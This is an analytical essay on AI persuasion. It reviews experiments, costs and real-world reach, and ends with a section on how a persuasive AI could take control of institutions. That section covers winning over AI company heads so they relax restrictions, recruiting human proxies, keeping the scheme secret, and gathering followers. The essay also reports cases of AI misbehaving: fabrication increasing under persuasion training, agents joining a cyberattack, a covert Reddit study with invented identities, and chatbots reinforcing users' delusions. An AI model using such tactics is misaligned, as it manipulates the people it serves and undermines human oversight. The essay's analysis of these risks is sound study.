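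Stronger training in persuasion can make models fabricate more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. The experiments in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting another player's beliefs in a game, and fabrications per game more than quadrupled. Combining penalties for misconduct with guidance on acceptable ways to persuade gave the best compromise between persuasiveness and honesty.

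Developers therefore have some control over how a model persuades, separate from its general capability. It is less clear that they can remove the ability, because a model that refuses to persuade may still be able to. They could at least train models to refuse more often. In the comparison of leading models described next, the chatbots almost always argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, though in one conversation Claude refused and discussed both sides instead.

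### Whether the most capable models persuade best

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the second experiment, from November 2025, chatbots argued against each participant's view on either the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some chatbots were told simply to persuade, and others to persuade with information. The figures below are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, compared with a placebo group.

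| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

General capability doesn't explain this ranking well. Grok was the least persuasive of the four models, although its developer, xAI, had reported that Grok 4 scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, and Anthropic had presented it as the best model for coding and computer use, which might suggest that technical and persuasive ability go together. Four models are too few to establish a correlation either way.

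The ranking is also uncertain. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. For the overall figures, it ranged from 2.9 to 5.1 points, because results differed between issues and between sides. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. On that issue, Claude led Grok by 6.0 points, about three standard errors of the difference, but it led GPT-5 by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance. A Claude model was also the strongest persuader in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

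Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5 ranked first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. It dropped 9.4 points, more than the overall gap between Claude and Grok. GPT-4.1 showed a smaller drop of the same kind in the first experiment, so this probably isn't due to chance. A test that gives every model the same instruction may partly measure how well that instruction suits each model.

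These results also complicate the idea that AI persuades mainly by supplying facts. Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominently each conversation used named sources, evidence and numbers, and found no clear relation between these ratings and how far people's views shifted. Views shifted much more in conversations where the chatbot suggested practical steps, such as signing a petition. But the chatbot may have suggested these steps because the person was already being persuaded, so this doesn't show that the suggestions persuaded anyone. The measure of evidence also differs from that in the other experiments, which counted claims.

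Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have substantially increased persuasiveness. Their main evidence is that an earlier experiment found no significant difference between an older model and human campaign material, while the chatbots in their first experiment were more persuasive than such material. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a video with a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The conclusion may be right, but they did not test the older model alongside the newer ones, so differences between the two experiments could account for part of the change.

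The most plausible interpretation is that general capability gives a model the knowledge and fluency it needs to persuade, while post-training and instructions determine how much it uses them for that purpose. If so, the risks from persuasion and from general capability are linked, but one can still rank them separately.

### Reasons to expect persuasion early or late

Even if developers can train persuasion and general capability separately, one may arrive well before the other. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces his post. Two years later, in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future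 of Intelligence*, he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

Altman gave no reasons in the post, but there are some good ones. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of which people wrote to persuade each other. Chatbots also already hold conversations, which don't require them to work reliably for days without supervision. And mistakes do less damage in persuasion than in technical work, where one false step ruins a proof. A persuader who makes one false claim among dozens may lose nothing by it. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

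The main reason to expect AI to become good at technical work before persuasion is that technical work gives better feedback. Software can run a program against tests within seconds, and a proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from each. Persuading a person takes minutes, and the result depends heavily on the person.

Because people's responses are noisy, detecting a small difference in persuasiveness can take thousands of conversations. As a rough calculation, suppose people's changes of opinion after a chat have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a developer wants to know whether one style of argument is one point better than another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the developer needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20², or about 6,300, conversations in each style.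 At 14 minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, as in the 2026 experiments, the participants' time for both styles would cost about £35,000.

That is a lot of money for one small lesson, but a large AI company could easily afford many such tests. Companies may also have cheaper data, since hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and some presumably say when an answer has changed their mind. These remarks would be unreliable, because people can be polite or change their minds back. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly because someone could use them, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train persuasive models.

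A related objection is that models get little direct practice at persuading people. They learn from text what people tend to say and believe, which is different from learning how to change people's minds. Post-training gives them some relevant experience, because developers often reward answers that human raters prefer, and pleasing a rater is a little like persuading one. But the rater judges the answer, and nobody checks a month later whether it changed what the rater believes.

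Developers can try to avoid both problems by having models practise on simulated people. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, note that a reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of a model's remarks worked. In their method, a language model plays the person being persuaded. After each turn, software estimates that model's beliefs from the scores the model assigns to possible next words, which gives the persuader fast, inexpensive feedback on every remark. But the persuader is learning to convince a language model, so the method will help with real people only as far as the simulation resembles them.

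Evolution is another reason to expect AI to become persuasive late. Winning allies and noticing attempts to cheat them probably helped our distant ancestors survive and have children, while solving equations did little for them. If so, humans may be poor at mathematics compared with what is possible, but close to the limit at persuading people and resisting persuasion. We would then expect AI to overtake humans at mathematics before it does at persuasion.

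There is little direct evidence for this argument. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, but they did not find such a limit. The 2026 experiments give a hint of support. Individual humans differed little in persuasive skill, with an estimated standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, as one might expect if they were all near a ceiling. But AI went well above that level when it could write faster, so the limit was probably how much a person can type in a few minutes. Any defences people evolved against persuasion developed among neighbours who spoke at human speed and whom they would meet again.

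### The forecast in late 2026

The persuasion part of Altman's forecast has already come true for typed conversations about policy. In the 2026 experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders, some of whom were world champion debaters, was higher than the AI average. The forecast remains open for in-person persuasion, high-stakes decisions and influence outside experiments, which Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks may be harder to achieve.

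The part of Altman's prediction about general intelligence is harder to judge, because he did not say what would count. If a system must be superhuman at every important mental task, including persuasion, then superhuman persuasion can't arrive later than general intelligence. The only real prediction is then that it will arrive "well before", and nobody can measure that gap until general intelligence arrives. If a system could qualify while remaining a mediocre persuader, the order would be a real prediction too, but people would have to agree on which tasks to include before they could test it.

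A more testable question is whether AI surpassed humans at persuasion before it surpassed them at technical work. In *Where is all the AI persuasion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats persuasion as a test of whether progress on tasks that are easy to check carries over to tasks that are not. AI has improved quickly at the easy-to-check tasks. Chen and colleagues note that leading models' accuracy on FrontierMath's research-level problems, excluding its hardest tier, rose from 1 to 41 per cent between June 2024 and December 2025.

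Progress has been even faster since then. *AI #189*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of computing per question. OpenAI warned that results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors, The Next Web reported. In computer security, the research organisation METR reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, after being given a test of their hacking skills.

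Judging by these dates, persuasion seems to have come first. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters began in October 2025, about a year before the release of the mathematical solutions. But the mathematics was a harder test. Every mathematician who had tried to solve these open problems had failed, whereas the debaters and canvassers persuaded many of the people they talked to, though less effectively than AI did. In a comparable test of persuasion, AI would have to win over people whom skilled human advocates had repeatedly failed to persuade.

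## AI persuasion outside experiments

People in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, but a voter who receives a message from a political chatbot can delete it. How much an AI system could change a society's opinions therefore depends on how many people engage with it, how often and for how long, as well as on how persuasive it is.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first has to receive a message and can only then accept or reject it. Most research on AI persuasion measures the second step alone. For a single round of contact, the average lasting effect on everyone a persuader approaches is

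share who engage × immediate shift in opinion × share of the shift that lasts.

The three factors multiply, so a persuader who becomes twice as convincing gains nothing if half as many people are willing to talk.

### What it costs to start a conversation

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured how many people would talk to a chatbot if offered $1 to do so. They advertised the offer on Meta's social media platforms. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two.

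In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' views were still 1.9 points from where they would otherwise have been after several months. If those 73 people changed their opinions as much, the average lasting effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be 73/8,253 × 1.9, or about 0.017 points. Counting all 102 people raises it to 0.023 points. Even the immediate shift of 12.9 points, applied to the 73 people, would average only about 0.11 points.

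These figures may be too high, because people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than those from a paid survey panel. David Rand, who co-authored the 2025 experiments on voters in three countries, also thinks it is hard for chatbots to get people to engage with them, according to AIhub's *ai chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Ordinary political advertising has a similar problem, since most people largely ignore it. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the costs of AI persuasion and political advertising. In their first experiment, which concerned college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points a month later. They used the 5-point figure to estimate what a campaign would pay for each additional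 supporter.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube video that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper in this table mainly because of one assumption. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside an experiment. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used 1 per cent, arguing that real campaigns usually achieve little and that experts tend to overrate persuasion. They made no such reduction for the chatbot. With the median answer, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7,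 making the chatbot roughly seven to ten times as expensive. Keeping the 1 per cent figure for the video but halving the chatbot's effect would also remove most of the chatbot's cost advantage.

Reaching enough people is another difficulty. The survey panel had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and having the chatbot talk to all of them would win an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would win about 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people who saw it. The researchers' estimate for the video was similar, at one vote for every 2,000 viewers. The rates are close because, although the chatbot's effect on each person it talked to was a hundred times the effect assumed for the video, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement talked to the chatbot.

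Newer models are more persuasive than the ones in this study. But doubling the effect of each conversation would only double the number of votes changed, while getting ten times as many people to talk to a model would multiply it by ten.

### People who already talk to a chatbot

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to get people to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots together had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that people talk to chatbots about politics.

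Suppose half of a country's adults use the same chatbot, and its operator has it hold one persuasive conversation with each. If the lasting shift is again 1.9 points, average opinion across all adults moves by 0.95 points. That is more than fifty times the result for the paid advertisement, with no improvement in persuasive skill.

Regular use also gives the operator a chance to repeat the message before its effect fades. Rand told the news agency AFP that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States, as Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports. If each day's conversations move a user by *d* points and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next day, the total approaches

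*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* / (1 − *r*).

If half of an effect remains after 30 days, the fraction that remains from one day to the next, *r*, is 0.5^(1/30), or about 0.977. A daily nudge of 0.1 points would then shift users' opinions by an amount that eventually levels off at about 4.4 points. If half of all adults used the chatbot, average opinion would shift by 2.2 points.

This calculation assumes that the hundredth nudge works as well as the first, which no experiment has shown. People might get bored, or learn to discount the chatbot's advice as the quiz takers did with Claude. Rival chatbots could also nudge people in other directions. But the calculation may be too cautious about how long the effect lasts. If the effect halved every month, about 3 per cent would remain after five months, but in the 2026 experiments about 15 per cent remained after five to ten months.

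An operator that tried this would also risk being caught, because journalists and rival companies can ask a public chatbot the same political questions many times and look for a slant. This works less well if the chatbot treats different users differently. Detecting the attempt from changes in users' opinions would be much harder. Under the assumptions used earlier for comparing styles of argument, finding a difference of 0.1 points would take more than 600,000 conversations in each group.

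Whoever controls the chatbot has the advantage of its existing users. A political campaign can't use that advantage without the company's cooperation, but a government might be able to force the company to cooperate. The model would be in a similar position to the company if it had acquired aims of its own without its developer noticing.

### The case for expecting little influence

Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, wrote in September 2026 that several bottlenecks would limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He accepts the experimental results but regards persuasiveness as the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing an opinion they have already formed is harder still. He expects the same bottlenecks to limit good uses, such as helping people quit smoking.

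The advertising results support him on attention, at least for persuaders who have to find their own audience. The evidence on established opinions is less favourable to him. Among participants in the 2026 experiments who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the groups that talked to humans. This is not a strong test, because some of these people may have had only a weak opinion about the pension age or the monarchy.

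Conspiracy theories are a good test of persuasion because people who believe in them are often hard to argue with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in such theories by 20 per cent, a reduction that was still present two months later. The experiment had no human persuader for comparison, but the result suggests that even firm beliefs can shift if people sit through the conversation, so getting their attention seems to be the bigger obstacle.

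Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, one would expect to see it working, but he finds no evidence of it outside experiments. That absence is good evidence that AI has not yet swung whole electorates by a large amount.

It is much weaker evidence about how well AI persuades the people it talks to. On the earlier assumptions about how much opinions vary, detecting an average effect of 0.017 points would take about 22 million people in each group, so a campaign could have a very persuasive chatbot and no visible influence. An effect that small would rarely matter, except in an extremely close election.

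### Forethought's estimate

Linch's article, published in October 2026, asks how good AI is at persuasion in a very broad sense. This includes changing one person's mind in conversation, but also building relationships, capturing attention, spreading new ideologies and deceiving people. Linch distinguishes four levels:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
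- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person
- persuaders who are meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways.

Linch places current AI somewhere between the first two levels, with moderate uncertainty, even while accepting that it has beaten professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments. Linch adds that experiments may understate what the models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits on how far they can push them, but regards the experiments as contrived, partly because the donations were so small.

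The main reason for the low estimate is that AI persuasion seems much rarer, with much less impact and reach, than one would expect if AI systems were as persuasive as professionals. Linch gives this overall impression more weight than the limited experimental evidence. The reasoning is sensible if persuasion includes finding an audience, just as being good at sales includes getting appointments as well as doing well in meetings.

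However, influence also depends on how often someone tries. Salespeople persuade customers for a living, while people mostly use chatbots for other things, such as writing code or doing homework. To infer AI's persuasive ability from its impact, researchers would need to know how many serious attempts at persuasion AI systems have made, and nobody seems to have counted. The chatbot in the advertising study also could not choose whom to approach or write its own advertisement, so its failure to attract people was partly due to a recruitment method that humans designed.

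Linch's estimate is therefore a reasonable description of how AI persuasion currently works in practice, but a less convincing measure of what the models could do if someone gave them an audience. An AI can be more persuasive than a professional in a typed conversation and still have less influence over a year, because the professional has a full schedule of meetings.

### The covert study on Reddit

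A few researchers have tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. A team at the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members can publicly acknowledge a reply that has changed their mind, so the forum has a built-in measure of success.

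According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users in changing people's minds. OpenAI had earlier paid contractors to rate GPT-4o's arguments of the same type, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. If persuasive skill follows a bell curve, the two results are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Linch treats the gap as a sign that laboratory tests can underestimate AI.

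But the contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, whereas the forum members reported whether it had persuaded them. Chen and colleagues note that judgements like the contractors' rarely correlate with actual effects on opinion, and they criticise OpenAI's evaluation for relying on them. The gap between the two tests could therefore come from the measure as much as from the setting.

The study was also a serious ethical failure. Forum members had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the AI posed as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

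Linch argues that the lack of ethics makes the results more realistic, because someone using AI to seize power or cause a catastrophe would lie as well. That is a good point about deception, but the forum was unusually favourable to the AI in other respects. Its members come to have their opinions challenged, so the AI did not need to win their attention. Saying that a comment has changed one's mind also takes little effort and doesn't show that the change will last.

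The false identities make it hard to tell what persuaded people. A reader can check a statistic about policing, but not whether an anonymous stranger has worked with abuse victims. Someone who accepts the stranger's conclusion because of that claimed experience is trusting a person who doesn't exist. Only hiding that the persuader is an AI may matter less. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on immigration, Claude was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human than when it identified itself as an AI, though it didn't invent a painful past to go with the claim.

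### Influence campaigns and scams

Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters and other members of the public. AI also writes a growing share of social media posts, and users sometimes ask a chatbot to weigh in on a public argument. These reports don't show how many people have changed their minds as a result.

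Text messaging may suit AI better than advertising does. Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers on some platforms already hold two-way conversations with voters. Answering every reply takes a lot of human labour. An AI can answer them cheaply, so a campaign can continue far more of the conversations it starts.

A fraudster needs only a few victims, so the average effect on everyone approached is the wrong measure for scams. If a fraudster messages 100,000 people, 1 per cent reply, and two of those 1,000 each lose $1,000, the fraudster takes $2,000 while average opinion barely changes. If human workers cost $3 per conversation, the scheme costs $3,000 and loses money. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid to run their chatbot, it costs $50 and is profitable, leaving aside the cost of sending the first messages.

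These numbers are only an illustration, because real scams can take weeks and would cost more than five cents per conversation. But AI can increase fraud without being more persuasive than the workers it replaces, and a scam could still be profitable if the AI were somewhat less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write that the limited supply of human workers has historically constrained scams, disinformation and personalised coercion.

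Low response rates also matter less to someone who wants to influence a particular person. If an attacker needs one administrator's password, the danger depends on whether that administrator replies and how much harm their cooperation could do.

### Attachment and trust

An argument gives someone a reason to change their mind, which they can check no matter who supplied it. Attachment makes people more likely to return to a source and to take it more seriously than others. Attachment is closer than argument to what people usually mean by charisma, and experiments that use single conversations with strangers can't measure it.

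Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships with them, which are one-sided bonds like those fans have with celebrities. They add that long-term use would be expensive for a campaign. That is true if the campaign has to pay people to talk to its chatbot, but many customers of AI companion companies pay the company to talk to its chatbot.

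The clearest public example of attachment involves GPT-4o. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests show that attached users can influence a company's decisions about a model. They are not evidence that GPT-4o tried to cause this, since users had their own reasons to want it back. Their attachment also did not protect the model permanently, since OpenAI later retired it. The protests don't show whether an AI could deliberately use such loyalty to get people to act on its behalf.

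Some users have also developed or deepened delusions during long conversations with chatbots, such as the belief that they have made a revolutionary scientific discovery. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

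Some of these users would have had the same symptoms of psychosis or mania without a chatbot, so the figures don't show how many people ChatGPT made ill. The figures also come from the company, and signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause or worsen, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots to different degrees and compare them over time.

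In the experiments, AI often argued against what people believed. In cases of delusion, the user usually introduces the belief, and the chatbot agrees with it and elaborates on it. Strengthening a belief that someone already wants to hold is probably easier than reversing one, so these cases don't show that a chatbot could persuade the same person of anything. They do suggest that a chatbot can influence people harmfully without superhuman arguments, and without anyone intending it to persuade.

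## How persuasion could give an AI control over institutions

An AI system that can change a stranger's mind about the pension age doesn't control anything yet. People who fear that persuasion could bring an AI to power rely on a longer argument:

1. AI can become far more persuasive than people.
2. It will be able to talk to people who hold power, or to very large numbers of other people.
3. Persuading them will give it lasting control over institutions such as companies, armies and governments.
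4. Those institutions will not adapt in time to prevent this.

Control is lasting if an institution keeps serving the AI's goals after the effect of any one conversation has worn off. The four premises depend on each other, because a system that already advises half a government needs less persuasive skill than one with access to only a few people. Guessing a probability for each premise separately and multiplying them would therefore be a mistake.

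### Early versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation among six "superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists the others as improving one's own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI could use manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so beating professional canvassers one at a time would fall far short. In the takeover he describes, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open. Persuasion would matter most during the secret preparation, while the AI still needs people's cooperation.

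Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warned that people who think only about superintelligence might overlook the danger from a comparatively "dumb" AI with one crucial ability, such as social manipulation. He suggested asking how good an AI would have to be at that ability to be dangerous.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, considered AI software that people use to persuade each other, which need not have goals of its own. His examples included news feeds that select what someone reads, chatbots that argue for an ideology, and coaching programs that tell a human persuader what to say next. He labelled the post as speculation and expected these tools to improve slowly, along with people's defences. He worried most that even a small decline in a society's ability to reason together would make it worse at noticing and solving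 its other problems, including the risks of AI.

In 2021 the AI researcher Beth Barnes described what strong persuasion would look like. People would talk to a charismatic simulated person for as long as they liked, knowing that it might lie and show them fake evidence, and about half of them would still trust it more than their other sources of information for at least the next few days. In a weaker version, an AI companion would, after some months, influence someone's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. Barnes guessed that persuasion, as a separate problem, was about a tenth as serious as the risk of misaligned AI in general. She also thought that AI might become highly persuasive years before it could plan over long periods, because developers can train persuasion in conversations that last minutes or hours.

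### How persuasive an AI could become

An informal scale of persuasive ability from an online forum helps to show what people disagree about. The version here omits the lowest level, persuasion worse than an ordinary person's.

| Level | What the persuader can do | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a friend who really wants something, or a good car salesman | People often agree in return for money, status or company, which an AI may not be able to offer |
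| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a new cause | Famous leaders may owe much of their success to circumstances and publicity |
| Many charismatic leaders at once | Do this with a great many people, fitting the approach to each | A hundred or so versions of a message may work nearly as well as millions |
| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means they don't understand | Human hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
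| Arbitrary control | Get a person to do anything their body is capable of | A brain may be too chaotic or complicated to steer with words and sounds |

The ladder's author would be surprised if any level above "many charismatic leaders at once" were possible. Current AI is more persuasive than ordinary humans in typed conversations about policy, but nobody in those experiments was persuaded to devote their life to a cause. The levels also combine the strength of an effect with the number of people affected, so an AI could reach millions of people, as the third level requires, without matching a charismatic leader's influence on any of them.

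The economist Bryan Caplan has objected to the most extreme claim about persuasion. He is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. He is very probably right. Nobody can test all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-word sequences that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows, but nothing known about how people respond to sentences suggests that one of them would work.

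Even if such a sequence existed, an AI would have to find it. Researchers can find harmless-looking inputs that make an AI model give an output of their choice, by studying the model's internal workings or trying huge numbers of variations on it. Nobody can copy a person such as Caplan and test a different sentence on each copy, but Kokotajlo points out that someone who steals a copy of an AI system can run such tests on it. An institution that transfers decisions from clerks to AI systems might therefore become easier to manipulate, even if the AI trying to manipulate it never gets better at persuading humans.

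Caplan's objection is weaker against the lower levels. Cult leaders have persuaded people to cut off their families and give away their money, but they used many more than ten words, and often isolation and group pressure as well.

A related objection is that a text channel limits even a vastly superior mind. A chess program that could beat any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and an AI that can only type may be in a similar position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contains the opposite claim, that a system which thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal." The chess example shows why better thinking doesn't guarantee this, but not how much a text channel would limit an AI.

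People have used role-play to test whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement. One person plays an AI confined to a computer, and another plays a gatekeeper who can release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in the best-known cases, and some gatekeepers let him out. But these gatekeepers knew they were exchanging messages with Yudkowsky and that releasing him would harm nobody. Real prisoners have stronger motives and years to work on their guards, and they rarely talk their way out. Prisons also don't normally let a single guard release a prisoner just for making a good case.

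The assumption that an AI can only use text is becoming less realistic, because AI systems can produce voices and video, and they can ask a person to make a phone call or attend a meeting. Past predictions give some reason to doubt the higher levels. The psychologist B. F. Skinner believed that advances in behavioural science would make powerful control over whole populations common, but the science turned out to be too hard.

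*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the sceptics differently, arguing that an AI doesn't need the higher levels of persuasion. Humans have taken over countries with human powers of persuasion, so a system that was only slightly better, and far more patient, could do the same. If this is right, the first premise of the argument is stronger than it needs to be. But the argument then relies more on its other premises, because a slightly superior persuader's success depends heavily on whom it can reach and what they can do for it.

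### Winning over a few decision-makers

The shortest route is to persuade someone who already has power, as Rasputin did. The AI would need regular private contact with that person, and would have to ask for things the person could do without having to explain them to many others.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. They tend to expect good outcomes from AI and, like most people, are biased towards things they helped make. A chief executive who came to trust a system completely could relax its restrictions, give it more computing power and put it in contact with the company's users, almost a billion people by the essay's count.

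This account of what such a person could do for an AI is plausible, but the claim that they would be especially easy to persuade is a guess. The heads of AI companies also hear more than most people about models that deceive their testers, and knowledge seems to protect people a little. In the British policy experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. These were members of the public, so the result may not apply to professionals.

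Dividing authority between several people is an old defence against bad or corrupt decisions. Simple arithmetic shows when it would help against a persuasive AI. Suppose the AI has the same chance of persuading each official, and its success with one doesn't affect its chances with the others.

| Who has to agree | If the chance with each is 30% | If the chance with each is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 30% | 60% |
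| A majority of a board of nine | 10% | 73% |
| Three officials who each have a veto | 3% | 22% |

A majority vote protects an institution well against a weak persuader, but a persuader who can win over most people will find a board easier to sway than a single chief. Vetoes help against both kinds of persuader. These comparisons assume that officials decide independently, whereas in reality they would talk to each other. A persuaded chair might bring the rest of the board along, or one member might recognise an argument that a colleague had repeated almost word for word and ask where it came from.

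When an AI persuades an official, the official keeps the authority. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* calls this "keyholder" power, because banks, companies and governments respond to a particular person's passwords, signatures and identity. An AI that has charmed a minister loses its influence when she resigns or starts listening to someone else.

To keep control of an institution, the AI would have to persuade its leader to make that control hard to remove. She might appoint like-minded successors, sign a contract that is expensive to cancel, or let the AI approve payments itself. Such steps usually leave records, and anyone who wants her job has a reason to read them.

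### Backing many people and keeping the winners

An AI could help many ambitious people instead of relying on one leader, and concentrate on those who do well. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls these people human proxies, meaning people who act in the world on behalf of an AI, knowingly or not. A city councillor who gets excellent speeches and campaign advice from a chatbot could be one without suspecting it.

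Small advantages compound along this route. Suppose a political career has five stages, such as winning a nomination and then a seat, and a typical candidate has a 20 per cent chance of passing each. Of 3,000 candidates, about one will pass all five (3,000 × 0.2⁵). If an AI's help raises the chance at each stage to 30 per cent, about seven will (3,000 × 0.3⁵). The AI's workload would also shrink, with only 900 people left to help after the first stage and 270 after the second.

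But the number of offices to win is limited. The higher figure assumes that the proxies' rivals lack equally good help, which is unlikely if anyone can subscribe to a similar system.

Secrecy becomes harder to keep as the number of proxies grows. If 3,000 people know they are working for an AI with plans of its own, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a journalist or the police, the chance that at least one will do so is 95 per cent. Proxies who don't know can't reveal it, but they also have no reason to obey the AI, so it can influence them only through advice they would have wanted anyway.

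Proxies may also stop cooperating once they succeed. Once elected, a president who owes her victory to an AI holds the powers of the office herself. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting on your behalf also has aims of their own. According to the essay, AI surveillance will probably reduce this problem for future dictators by letting them watch their subordinates more closely. That would give the AI power over a dictator only if he depended on it to run the surveillance and could not independently check its reports.

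A reader of the essay proposed a smaller version, in which a likeable but not especially clever AI brings together a few talented people who would never otherwise have worked together. Five people with different skills, who trust each other because they all trust the AI, could win over a politician or discredit critics of AI. This would take much less than superhuman strategy. But the reader had also noticed that most people who become attached to chatbots are not the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful for this. That is only an impression, and a different style of chatbot might attract different people.

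### Gathering a mass following

An AI could also try to win over the public. To control an institution this way, it would need people to act together at its request, not just agree with it in a survey.

Religions are the most successful example of gathering followers, but they also show how hard it is. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that most religious growth has come from high birth rates, conquest and adoption by states. Adults are hard to convert because they already have competing beliefs. But the essay argues that a god who actually answers prayers would win converts far more easily, and that an AI could target children if adults proved too difficult.

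If an AI tells each follower what that person wants to hear, its followers will discover the contradictions when they compare what it told them. But giving everyone the same message loses the benefit of tailoring its approach to each person. A movement needs many shared beliefs to act together, so the AI would have to personalise less as its following became more organised.

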